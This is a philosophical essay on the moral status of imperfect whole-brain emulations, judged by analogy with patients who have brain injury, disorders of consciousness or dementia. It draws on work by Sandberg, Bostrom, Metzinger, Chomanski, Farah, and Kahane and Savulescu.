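# Brain injury and dementia as guides to the moral status of imperfect brain emulations

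## Partly faithful brain emulations and the patients they are compared with

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into a computer. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model of its cells and their connections, and run the model, which should then behave much as the original brain did. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Philosophers are interested in it partly because a working copy of a person might matter morally in the way the person does.

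Early brain emulations would probably be degraded, meaning that some brain functions would be missing or distorted. A scan might miss some kinds of connection, or a model might reproduce vision well and memory badly. It is hard to say from first principles how anyone ought to treat a degraded emulation, but medicine already deals with people whose brains have lost functions. People in a minimally conscious state, people with advanced dementia and people who have lost the use of one brain region to a stroke all have moral status, which means that they matter for their own sake and others owe them something. If an emulation lacked the same functions as one of these patients, perhaps it would have the same claims on us.

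Comparing brain emulations with patients requires both technical and ethical work, which has mostly been done by people who weren't writing for each other. The main surveys of brain emulation leave ethics aside, and the clinical ethics of brain injury was developed with patients in mind. Applying a conclusion about patients to emulations is an inference that needs its own argument.

### Emulation and simulation

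The working vocabulary comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed computer science's distinction between a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, and an emulation, which reproduces the internal causal workings that lead to those results, at some chosen level of detail.

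They also put this formally. Suppose that a system S is in state x(t) at time t and receives an input I. One rule, f, fixes the state it moves to next:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

A second rule, g, fixes what the system puts out in a given state:  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, T, has a state X and rules F and G. T simulates S if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. T emulates S if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then agree because the internal states of both systems change in the same way, not just because G was chosen to make the outputs match.

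Brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, so two copies with minutely different starting points would soon diverge, and no copy would meet a strict standard of fidelity. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, on which the model's error need only stay below the brain's own noise. The copy may then do something the original didn't do, as long as the original might have done it. This is useful for thinking about damage, since a departure from the original isn't automatically a defect. A copy may order tea where the original ordered coffee and still be well within the noise, but it would fall outside the noise if it couldn't recognise faces.

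*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps the same distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model is a simulation, however well it imitates the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

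Sandberg and Bostrom reserve "emulation" for a one-to-one model that has all the relevant properties of the system, and call a model with only some of them a simulation. The idea of a degraded emulation fits awkwardly with this definition, because a copy with a missing function wouldn't count as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues first ask whether a model has the minimum biological structure to be a candidate emulation, and then ask, as a separate and quantitative question, how faithfully it predicts the biological original. Under their approach, a degraded emulation can be a model that has the required structure but predicts the original poorly.

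All-or-nothing definitions would also hide a difference that matters a good deal for the comparison with patients. A model that lacks a working memory system but runs the rest of the brain on the right internal dynamics has something in common with a patient who has lost that system. A model that only produces such a patient's outputs, by some unrelated mechanism, resembles the patient only outwardly, as an actor would.

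### Where partial success falls

Sandberg and Bostrom divided success in brain emulation into levels. The lowest are preparatory: a parts list of the objects in a brain at some size scale (1a), a complete three-dimensional scan (1b), and a database that combines the two (2). At level 3, the functional brain emulation, the model runs and produces a substantial range of the basic brain activity typical of the species, such as the patterns of deep sleep or of waking. At level 4, it shows the species' full range of behaviour and capacity to learn, but does not reproduce a particular individual. At level 5, the individual brain emulation, its activity resembles one particular brain's more than any other's, and it keeps most of that brain's memories and skills.

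Sandberg and Bostrom list three criteria above these levels for completeness, but don't examine them. An emulation might fill a social role well enough that acquaintances couldn't tell it from the original (6a). It might have the same kinds of subjective experience as the original (6b). Or it might continue the original person, so that someone about to be scanned could rationally care about its future as their own (6c). They say it isn't obvious how these three criteria relate, or how far reaching levels 4 and 5 would also satisfy them. They therefore leave open the question most people would ask first about a damaged copy, which is whether it is conscious at all.

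Sandberg and Bostrom's success levels don't include one for partial success. They mention "partial brain emulations", meaning models of a subsystem or a small volume of brain, but don't assign them a level. Their level 5 assumes that the original brain was "fully functioning". A degraded emulation can still reach some levels and not others, and some of the possible results resemble clinical conditions. A model that reached only level 3 would have waking activity without normal behaviour, much like patients who are awake but show no sign of awareness. A model at level 4 would be a generally competent human mind without any particular person's memories, a little like someone with a very severe loss of autobiographical memory. These parallels are loose, and they cover only what is missing, not how it came to be missing.

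The phrase "fully functioning" also fails to distinguish fidelity, which is how closely the copy matches the original, from the number of functions present. An accurate scan of a man with dementia should yield an emulation with dementia, which would be faithful but impaired. A poor scan of a healthy woman might yield a similarly impaired emulation that is not faithful to her. Both are degraded emulations in the sense used here.

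We can't determine how degraded an emulation is by counting its neurons either. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons in its target, which is a sensible convention for comparing projects. They give the human brain about 86 billion neurons, with 69 billion in the cerebellum, 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, and fewer than 1 billion everywhere else. A model of a human brain could therefore meet the 90 per cent threshold without half the cortex, or without anything outside the cortex and cerebellum, including the brainstem, where a small injury can put a person into a coma.

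Researchers also haven't settled how much biological detail a model needs, so it is hard to say in advance which omissions would count as damage. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions, and informally polled the experts at their 2007 workshop. The consensus was levels 4 to 6, roughly from networks of spiking neurons to the chemistry inside cells. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as open. The components whose importance they describe as unknown include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond) and particular proteins.

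### What researchers have emulated by late 2026

Progress toward emulation is still confined to small animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, joined to a simulated body, reproduce basic behaviours. A fruit fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 covers more than 127,400 neurons, wired according to a complete connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which). It got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming, although its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems joined this model to a simulated fly body, which The Decoder covered in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes a newer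 fly connectome and a preliminary dataset that pairs wiring and activity in a single larval zebrafish. Hobbyists have since used the male connectome to make virtual flies play video games, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* describes a model of about 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, for which the Allen Institute supplied data from its cell and connectivity atlases. No connectome of a whole mouse brain exists. Work at human scale is limited to feasibility tests. One model has 86 billion neurons, but takes its wiring from brain imaging in blocks three millimetres across. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using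 up to thousands of GPUs*, project from scaling tests with randomly wired networks that a new supercomputer could hold a network of 20 billion neurons, about the size of the human cortex. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre.

The fly is therefore the only fairly concrete example of what a degraded emulation might look like. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that plasticity, learning, hormonal change and internal state are largely missing. A living fly reacts differently to sugar when it is hungry and when it is full, but the virtual fly largely lacks these states. Visual input, which the company calls "decorative", reaches the brain model but hardly affects what the body does. Some people have nonetheless worried about the fly's welfare, and one Reddit user suggested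 that people were torturing it. Mineault answers that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains aren't conscious. He may well be right, but incompleteness alone can't be the reason, because brain-injured patients are incomplete too and many of them are conscious.

### The patients

Brain injury can separate several things that everyday speech treats as one. Wakefulness is arousal, shown by open eyes and alternating periods of sleep and waking. Awareness is having experiences, of oneself or one's surroundings. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the subject. The ability to respond means being able to show awareness through movement or speech. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular choice.

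Wakefulness, awareness, responsiveness and decision-making capacity can each occur without some of the others. A dreamer has experiences without being awake. A patient can be awake, with open eyes, and give no sign of experiencing anything. A paralysed patient can be fully aware but unable to show it, while a reflex is a response that requires no awareness. Many people who are awake, aware and talkative lack the capacity to make some particular decision. Capacity depends on the decision, so someone with mild dementia may be able to choose who should look after her money but not to weigh up a complicated operation.

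The main conditions differ in what the patient loses and what the patient keeps.

| Condition | What the patient loses | What the patient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Coma | Wakefulness, and with it every sign of awareness; the eyes stay closed even under strong stimulation | Some reflexes, and in some cases unaided breathing |
| Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (UWS), formerly the vegetative state | All behavioural signs of awareness | Wakefulness, with open eyes and a cycle of sleep and waking; reflexes |
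| Minimally conscious state (MCS) | Consistent responses, and usually any reliable communication | Wakefulness, and slight signs of awareness that come and go but recur, such as following a moving object with the eyes |
| Cognitive motor dissociation (CMD) | Any behavioural response to commands | The ability to follow commands in brain activity, which recordings or scans can pick up |
| Locked-in syndrome | Nearly all voluntary movement, including speech | Consciousness and most cognition; typically blinking and vertical eye movements |
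| Dementia | Gradually, memory, language, orientation and planning, and in time the capacity for most decisions | Wakefulness and awareness, and often feelings, likes and dislikes until late in the illness |
| Focal brain damage | Whatever depended on the injured region, for instance part of the visual field or fluent speech | Most other functions, usually including wakefulness and awareness |

A patient can fit more than one row. At the bedside, a patient with CMD can look exactly like a patient with UWS, which is why the newer name for that state refers to unresponsiveness and implies nothing about the mind. Awareness that a bedside examination fails to reveal is called covert awareness, and its discovery in some patients has made clinicians wary of assuming that a patient who doesn't respond has no experience. The clearest warning is the locked-in patient, who may be following every word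 even though, judged by movement alone, she is among the most impaired people in the hospital.

Unlike the other cases, dementia follows a long period in which the patient was a competent adult with settled views. She may have left an advance directive, with instructions for when she can no longer make decisions. An emulation would also have a predecessor, the person whose brain was scanned, who might have left instructions too.

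A degraded emulation's counterpart patient is the human patient with the same pattern of lost and preserved functions. Finding that patient means assessing the emulation's wakefulness, awareness, response and capacity, and response is the most likely of these to mislead. The fly's brain model reaches its simulated body through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain, and Eon Systems set by hand how strongly each of that handful acts on the body. If a behaviour never appears, it may be missing from the brain model, or the connection that would have expressed it may be missing. A human emulation whose speech output nobody had connected would be locked in because of how it was built.

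### The argument from analogy

The reasoning that leads from patients to emulations has a simple shape.

1. A patient with a certain functional profile has a certain moral status.
2. A given emulation has the same profile.
3. So the emulation has the same status.

Suppose a man in a minimally conscious state follows a mirror with his eyes on some days and squeezes a hand on request about one time in five. His doctors and family owe him protection from pain and serious attention to his interests. Now suppose an emulation of a different, healthy person runs so badly that it does only the equivalent of these things, about as often. By this argument, its operators owe it the same protection and attention.

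The conclusion doesn't follow without three further premises: that the patient's status depends on his profile, that the two profiles match, and that no other difference between the patient and the emulation matters. The first premise doesn't imply the third, because a patient's status might also depend on something else that all patients have, just as a match needs air as well as a strike to light. Comparisons between patients wouldn't reveal this other factor, because it is present in all of them.

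Doctors treat patients differently according to what they can still do, but these differences in treatment needn't reflect differences in moral status. A comatose patient and a locked-in patient need very different care, yet one may hold that they matter equally. Even people who accept the premise that status depends on a patient's profile of capacities disagree about which parts of the profile matter. For some it is experience, perhaps only sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Others include memory, agency and the ties between a person now and the same person earlier, which makes dementia the hard case. Focal brain damage tests the premise in another way, because it shows which functions a person can lose and still have experiences. Those functions are poor candidates for what experience depends on.

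The matching premise is more of an empirical matter, and how hard it is to establish depends on what the profile includes. If the profile lists only outward behaviour, a match is fairly easy to check, but dependence looks false, because a locked-in patient does almost nothing and nobody concludes that she counts for almost nothing. If the profile includes experience, dependence looks much better, but claiming a match then means claiming that the emulation has experiences, which is what a sceptic about emulations denies. The idea of a counterpart patient suggests a middle course, which is to list functions: what the system takes in, what it retains, whether it can follow an instruction, and whether it learns to avoid what injures it. This makes the premise testable without assuming that the emulation has experiences. Some other argument is then needed to show that a system with these functions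 also has the experiences that go with them in a human being.

Even a match in functions is easy to get wrong. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a network based on a nematode's connectome that learned to steer the body of a virtual fruit fly. If a worm's wiring can produce the movements of a fly, then fly-like movement is weak evidence of a fly-like brain. Builders also can't simply look up what their emulation can do, because, as Sandberg and Bostrom point out, one could know all the components of a brain and how they interact without learning how these produce consciousness or intelligence. Someone who leaves out a component by mistake may not know which function was lost with it, and will have to examine the emulation much as a neurologist examines a patient. Later sections consider whether this comparison holds, by asking whether the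 errors that emulations are likely to contain resemble brain injuries at all, and whether anybody could detect covert awareness in an emulation that doesn't respond. The comparison is easiest for an accurate copy of an already injured brain, because the scan preserves the pattern of loss.

Whether patients' protection carries over to emulations then depends on the remaining premise, that no other difference between them matters. An emulation has no living body and isn't a member of the human species. Its operators may be able to pause it, copy it, or restore an earlier version. Some people will say that these differences don't affect what we owe to a mind. Others think that medicine protects its most impaired patients because they are human beings, whatever they can or can't do, in which case a perfect match of profiles would be irrelevant. The material an emulation runs on may matter too.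 Sandberg and Bostrom note that success at level 6b, the emulation with experiences, presupposes multiple realisability, the thesis that the same mental state can occur in different physical stuff. If that is false for experience, an emulation might match every function of its counterpart patient and still have no experiences, leaving nobody to protect.

If all three premises are true, the emulation has a moral status, but we would still have to decide whether its impaired existence is a bad one and whether anyone may end it, as we do for patients. Rejecting a premise removes one reason for thinking that a degraded emulation matters, but the emulation might still matter for reasons that no patient illustrates.

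## The view that a damaged emulation should be treated like the corresponding patient

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 report on whole-brain emulation, has come close to defending the argument from analogy outright. His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposed a "principle of analogy" for deciding how to treat virtual animals. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his central recommendation that we suppose an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original" and treat it accordingly. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* quotes a version with an exception, under which we should treat an emulation as we would the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence".

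Sandberg proposes a default for people who don't know whether emulations have minds. He doesn't claim that they do, and evidence can overturn the default.

### Acting without knowing

The default of treating a damaged emulation like the corresponding patient has some basis in the causal structure that an emulation is meant to share with its original. The press release *Can software suffer?* (2014) reproduces a passage in which Sandberg writes that once researchers have copied the lower-level functions, the higher-level ones follow from them. If experience is one of those higher-level functions, a good enough copy of a mouse would have experiences too, though Sandberg accepts that experience might not be one of them. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes him listing several assumptions behind emulation, including functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the role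 it plays, not its material. Sandberg thinks that building emulations would be a way to test these assumptions.

Researchers have to decide how to treat emulations before they have the results, because the test requires running the emulations. The results may not settle much either. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg predicts that people won't agree on whether software can suffer and that there will be no easy way to prove it. He therefore recommends "better safe than sorry". Giving virtual painkillers to a mouse emulation that feels nothing wastes a little effort, but withholding them from one that feels pain hurts an animal needlessly, and may hurt it again each time researchers rerun the experiment.

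A simple inequality captures this reasoning. Let p be the probability that the emulation can suffer, H the harm that a precaution would prevent if it can, and C the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth taking when

p × H > C

Sandberg told Ars Technica that programmers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. Preventing an emulation's pain should therefore take little effort, and even a low probability that it can suffer would justify that effort. He also doubts that we have much reason to put this probability near zero just because we have never encountered suffering software, since none of us has ever been software.

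Another of Sandberg's arguments doesn't depend on p. He writes that if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, then "the same cruel impulse is present" when somebody pinches an emulated mouse's tail. This argument concerns the person doing the pinching, so it holds even if the emulated mouse feels nothing. But it does little to protect a damaged emulation, because the more likely threat is an engineer who deletes it to free up a server and feels no cruel impulse.

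### From laboratory animals to people

Sandberg begins with animals because researchers probably will too. According to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*, he expects them to start with animals such as pond snails and fruit flies and then move on to mice. It is fairly clear what "treat it accordingly" would mean for animals, because research on them already has rules. *The Interests of Digital Minds* explains that in the United Kingdom every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs a licence. Few rules anywhere protect other invertebrates. Under Sandberg's principle, researchers would therefore face limits on how much pain they may cause an emulated mouse, but almost no restrictions on how they treat an emulated fly.

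He applies the same reasoning to people. He told Live Science that a suffering human emulation is as bad as a suffering human, and that even if we doubt that emulated people feel anything or deserve rights, "it is better to assume they do".

The principle implies much more for human emulations than for animal ones. Researchers may humanely kill a laboratory mouse at the end of an experiment, and they don't need its consent to use it. They may not kill a human subject or experiment on one without consent. Treating a human emulation like a human being would therefore give it a right to go on existing and a right to refuse to take part, as well as protection from pain.

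These extra protections may be expensive, which weakens the argument from uncertainty. Someone who sees a one in a hundred chance that an emulation feels anything might gladly pay for virtual painkillers but hesitate to pay to run it for a century. That person need not regard emulated people as lesser beings. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. On their view, an emulation that shared a patient's mind and relationships would have the patient's full claims. The person hesitates because they don't know whether the emulation shares them.

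### Emulation "patients"

Sandberg applies his principle to damaged emulations. He told Live Science that early scans might be flawed and produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". The passage that BioEdge quotes adds that if it would be wrong to pull the plug on the corresponding biological human, it would be wrong to pull the plug on the emulation. Researchers might therefore end up with many emulation "patients" that use a lot of resources, provide no insight into how to improve the technology, and have no realistic prospect of a cure.

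The general principle compares an emulation with its original, but this view compares it with a human in the same condition. Suppose a scan of a healthy woman yields an emulation that seems awake and distressed but can't put a sentence together. Its original is a competent adult, while the corresponding patient has a serious brain injury. We shouldn't treat the emulation as a competent adult, even as a precaution. Wrongly assuming that it can suffer would waste some care, but if we wrongly assume that it can make its own decisions, we may take a garbled "delete me" as a considered request and carry it out. So uncertainty gives us a reason to presume that a damaged emulation can suffer, but we should check whether it can make decisions, as doctors do when a patient with a brain injury faces a serious choice.

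Under this view, the patients would accumulate. Engineers usually get a complicated system to work by building versions that fail, finding the fault and trying again. A team that ran a new version every week and found a serious fault each time would have about a hundred patients after two years. People with brain injuries eventually die, but an emulation on well-maintained hardware might not, so the number could keep growing for as long as the work went on. The team would also have a conflict of interest, because the people who would have to pay for an emulation's upkeep would be deciding whether it was a patient or a failed program.

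Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, argue that an emulation which reproduces every function of a healthy human brain must also reproduce its propensity to mental disorder. So even a well-built emulation could start out healthy and become a patient later. They mention flaws from the building process as a separate source of disorder but don't discuss them further.

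Doctors may lawfully withdraw life support from some severely injured patients, and Sandberg's principle would presumably let researchers switch off the corresponding emulations on the same terms. He is unsure whether researchers could instead store a damaged emulation and try to make a better version, an option that no hospital has. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports a talk in which Sandberg said that emulations might have rights and yet have "existences not worth experiencing", or be unable to express their wishes. If an emulation is suffering and nobody can relieve it, keeping it running as a precaution could be a worse mistake than switching it off.

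The cost of caring for a growing number of incurable emulations is a better argument against creating them than against the principle. Some readers will take it as a sign that the principle is wrong, but the cost of care is not evidence that there is nobody to care for. Hospitals care for many expensive patients who will never recover.

### Metzinger's case against creating them

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made that argument about conscious machines in general in 2003, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo. He imagines researchers applying for money to engineer human infants with cognitive and emotional deficits, to study their psychological development. He says everyone would find the proposal appalling, and he hopes no ethics committee in a democracy would approve it. But he argues that the first machines to meet the minimum conditions for conscious experience could be very like those infants.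 They would have all kinds of functional deficits and would experience them, and they would have no political lobby and no representative on an ethics committee.

The reasoning applies to emulations with little adjustment. A first attempt at copying a brain is unlikely to get everything right, and if it gets enough right to produce experience, the result may be a conscious being with something badly wrong with it. Chomanski describes how Metzinger and others have since developed the worry that researchers might create suffering through engineering errors and be unable to stop it, because they can't tell when a system has become conscious and so wouldn't notice the suffering. Metzinger proposes an outright ban on research into artificial consciousness, while others who share the concern, such as the philosopher John Basl, favour milder measures.

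The analogy is imperfect because Metzinger's imaginary researchers want the infants to be impaired, whereas people who build emulations want a healthy copy. A closer parallel might be a fertility clinic that tries a new technique, knowing that the first hundred children will probably have severe brain damage and hoping that later ones won't. The clinic would be reckless rather than intending to impair anyone, but an ethics committee would reject its plan too. It is also less certain than Metzinger suggests that the emulations would suffer from their deficits. People with lifelong cognitive impairments often enjoy their lives, and an emulation that lacked some ability might not miss it. However, Metzinger's argument requires only a serious risk of misery, which nobody could rule out for the first few emulations.

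Metzinger's argument doesn't settle how to treat a damaged emulation once it exists. If somebody engineered the infants, we would condemn the researchers and look after the infants. The infants' claims on us would be just as strong even though nobody should have made them. The makers' duties might well be greater than a stranger's. Schwitzgebel and Garza think people who create an artificial mind take on obligations like those of a parent to a child. Still, two people could accept Metzinger's argument and disagree completely about what to do next, one favouring lifelong care and the other a quick and painless shutdown.

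This question would still matter under a ban, because people might create a conscious emulation by accident. For example, a laboratory modelling a brain to study epilepsy could sincerely but mistakenly believe that the model feels nothing.

### Whether institutions can protect an emulation that can't complain

Bartlomiej Chomanski, a philosopher at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, rejects an outright ban. He first supposes that researchers can detect and limit the suffering of emulations, which he calls "sims". Even then, he thinks it might be wrong to create beings who are so completely in other people's power.

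Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from A, who is free to withhold it. Chomanski adds that B is less vulnerable if several independent people could supply what B needs, if the need is less important, or if rules limit A's freedom to refuse. Emulations would be extremely vulnerable by this measure, since anyone with access to the computer could erase or alter them. Small children are similarly vulnerable, but they grow out of it, and an emulation with an adult's mind might never do so.

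To test whether extreme vulnerability makes it wrong to create emulations, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to let a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, grow into a child with good prospects. The genie will also implant a device that lets one man, Balthasar, change the child's moods and personality or kill the child at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone in his world reliably does what justice requires, but not if his world is full of sadists. Whether creating such a vulnerable being is wrong therefore depends on what people are likely to do with their power, and in a world of ordinary, fairly selfish people, that depends a great deal on institutions.

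Licences, inspections and penalties are the obvious ways to protect emulations, but Chomanski is sceptical of them because the officials would be no more virtuous than the scientists. He cites studies which found that child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and he notes that researchers lack workable criteria for judging whether research ethics boards do their job. He would prefer emulations to earn an income and hire protection agencies, which would compete for their business and lose it if they did badly. The comparison is a little unfair to the inspectors, because it sets their disappointing record against agencies that have no record.

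A badly damaged emulation couldn't use this market because it couldn't earn money, compare agencies, or leave one that neglected it. Chomanski concedes this about animal emulations, because they couldn't sign contracts and might be unable to communicate their choices. The concession seems to cover severely damaged human emulations too. He does say that if an emulation continues the original person, people could arrange its protection before their scan. This resembles an advance directive and would help somewhat, but the person wouldn't know what damage to plan for, and if scanning destroyed her brain, she couldn't change agencies if things went wrong.

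Chomanski suggests that when emulations can't speak for themselves, other people should be able to sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This would give outsiders a reason to look for abuse, but also a reason to hope for it. He thinks other institutions, such as companies selling liability insurance to the people who build emulations, might limit that second incentive.

Lawsuits seem the most promising of Chomanski's proposals for a damaged emulation, but a plaintiff would have to show that somebody was harming it. A court can examine a dog's wounds and hear testimony about how it behaves around its owner. An unresponsive emulation may offer no comparable evidence, and its owner will say that there is nobody there to harm. Chomanski initially supposed that we could know when emulations suffer, which is especially doubtful for damaged ones. The court would need a rule for cases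 where nobody knows, and Sandberg's principle could supply one by putting the burden of proof on the owner. Institutions of this kind would therefore depend on some such presumption, so it matters whether it is reasonable.

### Whether the principle assumes too much

The reason to presume that an emulation has its original's mental properties is that it shares the original's causal structure. In a damaged emulation, some of that structure is missing or wrong. The presumption may still hold if the faulty part has nothing to do with experience, but if experience depends on that part, we are presuming what the fault puts in doubt.

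Doctors have more reason to presume that an unresponsive patient may be aware than anyone has to presume it of an emulation that has never worked properly. They know that the patient was aware before her injury and that she still has the same brain, so they are asking whether she has lost that awareness. Nobody can say that the emulation ever had experiences to lose. The person whose brain was the model for it certainly had them, but we are trying to find out whether copying that brain preserved them.

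How serious this is depends on the kind of damage. An accurate copy of an injured but conscious brain is the easiest case for Sandberg, because the copy has the same structure as a brain we know to be conscious. The presumption also looks sound if a copy of a healthy brain is accurate except that it lacks colour vision, since people without colour vision are plainly conscious. It looks much weaker if the builders have made an unknown number of errors in unknown places. Even an emulation with no obvious faults might be doubtful, because scientists haven't agreed on what a "good enough" emulation would be, as an article from the McGovern Institute at MIT points out.

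Sandberg's exception for countervailing evidence ought to help here, but it is hard to apply to damaged emulations. He told Ars Technica that if an emulation's internal electrical activity didn't look like the real animal's, this would suggest that the copy wasn't close at all. Activity like an epileptic seizure might also mean that there was probably no consciousness, although he found that case closer to being worrying. But injured human brains also have abnormal electrical activity, and many people with such injuries are conscious. Some people stay aware throughout a seizure, and those who lose consciousness still have a claim to care, since they will normally wake up. If any marked departure from healthy activity were enough to set aside the presumption, it would no longer apply to most damaged emulations.

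A more workable test would compare the emulation with a patient who has the corresponding damage. Activity that looked abnormal compared with a healthy brain's would by itself be weak evidence that the exception applies, while activity unlike that of any conscious patient would be much stronger evidence. The test would make the exception usable only with detailed clinical knowledge of which abnormal patterns accompany awareness in humans. It would also be more informative about emulations that fail in the ways brains do than about those with faults no human brain has had.

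Sandberg could reply that he only asks us to assume that an emulation *could* have its original's mental properties. Damage may lower the probability that it does, but rarely to zero, and even a low probability justifies cheap precautions such as pain relief. That seems right, so we shouldn't treat damaged emulations as mere broken software. But it doesn't fully justify treating them as patients, because some of the care we owe patients is very expensive, and we provide it knowing that they are people who have had experiences and may still have them. To justify keeping a damaged emulation running for decades on the same grounds, we would need better evidence that it has experiences at all.

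## The view that what matters is whether the emulation has experiences

Many philosophers would say that a being has moral status because it has experiences. On their view, a damaged emulation's likeness to a patient matters only as evidence that the emulation has experiences. An emulation that has lost speech, memory, reasoning and every trace of the original's personality still matters if it can experience anything. If it can't, nobody owes it anything, however closely it resembles a patient.

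Proponents of this view disagree about which experiences count. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* cites Peter Singer, Christine Korsgaard and Martha Nussbaum for the view that moral standing depends on sentience, and David Chalmers for the view that it depends on consciousness, whether or not any experience feels good or bad. The two views rarely differ about human beings, but they could differ about emulations. Suppose a team copied the visual and auditory systems well but left out whatever makes experiences pleasant or unpleasant. The emulation might see colours and hear music without minding anything that happened to it. It would then have moral standing on Chalmers's view but not on the sentience view.

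### Looking for experience in the brain

If experience is what matters, the fact that behaviour can hide it is a serious problem. Farah (2008), a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *Neuroethics and the Problem of Other Minds* that evidence from the brain is in principle a better guide to experience than behaviour is. We usually work out what other people feel by analogy with ourselves. I say "ouch" when I stub my toe and feel pain, so when Joe stubs his toe and says "ouch", I conclude that he feels pain too. Farah compares behaviour to an indicator light, which somebody can disconnect or switch on by other means. A patient with brain damage might feel pain without being able to say so, and Joe might be acting.

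Farah thinks brain activity is more than a reliable sign of pain, because it isn't merely an effect of the pain. According to some theories, including the usual forms of functionalism, pain is a brain state. According to others, mental states "supervene" on physical ones, meaning that two people couldn't differ mentally without also differing physically. On all these theories, if we knew which brain state went with pain and were sure that someone was in it, we could be equally sure that they were in pain.

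Her main example is the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain. People who take morphine often say they still feel pain but it bothers them less, and the drug mainly affects activity in this region. Farah infers that the region's activity reflects suffering and not just the sensation of pain. In one study, researchers applied painful stimuli to 15 patients in a persistent vegetative state (now UWS). The stimuli activated the midbrain, thalamus and primary sensory cortex, as they do in healthy people, but not the anterior cingulate. This suggests that the signals arrived without causing suffering, although Farah accepts that neuroscientists don't yet know exactly which brain states go with which experiences.

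The builders of an emulation could inspect the state of every part of it, which no scanner can do for a patient. They could therefore tell that the model of the anterior cingulate was highly active even if the emulation couldn't speak or move. The emulation would be suffering if functionalism is true and the model plays the right role, but not if pain is a particular kind of biological event. Supervenience doesn't settle the question, because an emulation and a brain are physically different, so they may differ mentally too.

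Farah faces a similar problem with animals. She supposes that minds become less alike as brains do, but says we don't know which similarities matter or how quickly the resemblance declines. Her problem is milder because a bat has an anterior cingulate cortex, whereas an emulation has only a computer model of one.

### Why finding consciousness might not favour prolonging life

Even if the evidence shows that a badly damaged emulation is conscious, it may not follow that its operators must keep it running. Kahane and Savulescu's *Brain damage and the moral significance of consciousness* questions the assumption that consciousness is a strong reason to keep a patient alive. People on both sides of disputes over life support had shared that assumption. When brain scans began to suggest that some patients diagnosed as vegetative were conscious, most people concluded that those patients must be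 kept alive.

Kahane and Savulescu begin by asking what kind of consciousness the assumption is about. The word can mean being awake, having information available for reasoning, being aware of oneself, or having experiences. They think the last of these, phenomenal consciousness, is the morally relevant kind, because it gives someone a point of view from which life can go well or badly. It would be odd to call a life good for the person living it if there was nothing it was like to live it.

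But a patient with a point of view can be harmed as well as benefited. If we learn that she is conscious, we know that continued life could be good or bad for her, but not which. That depends on how her experiences feel, whether she gets what she wants, and whether she can still have things like friendship, knowledge and achievement. Many of these require what Kahane and Savulescu call sapience, which covers beliefs, desires and the ability to reason.

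Kahane and Savulescu then consider patients with different degrees of sapience. A patient with very little sapience may feel pain, and any pleasures may be moments with little connection to one another, so she loses little by dying. A patient with a lot of sapience has more to live for in principle, but if she can't move or speak, she may want many things and get none of them. Kahane and Savulescu therefore argue that the reasons against preserving a patient's life might be stronger when she retains significant cognitive function.

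This last step is the least secure, because it relies on a guess about what such a life is like. In surveys, many locked-in patients who can communicate say they are happy. The earlier steps don't depend on that guess, and they seem right to me for both patients and emulations: consciousness makes a being's welfare matter, but we still need to know how the being is faring.

In *Functional neuroimaging and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment from vegetative patients*, Wilkinson, Kahane and colleagues (2009) apply this reasoning to hospital decisions and give reasons for and against continuing life-sustaining treatment. A conscious patient may enjoy having her family around her, and a response in the scanner may mean she has a better chance of recovering. But brain imaging strongly suggests that minimally conscious patients feel pain, which they mostly can't report, and a patient who is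 fully conscious but can't communicate at all may be in something like the worst kind of solitary confinement. Wilkinson and colleagues also point out that doctors already withdraw treatment from some fully conscious patients, for example when the patient asks.

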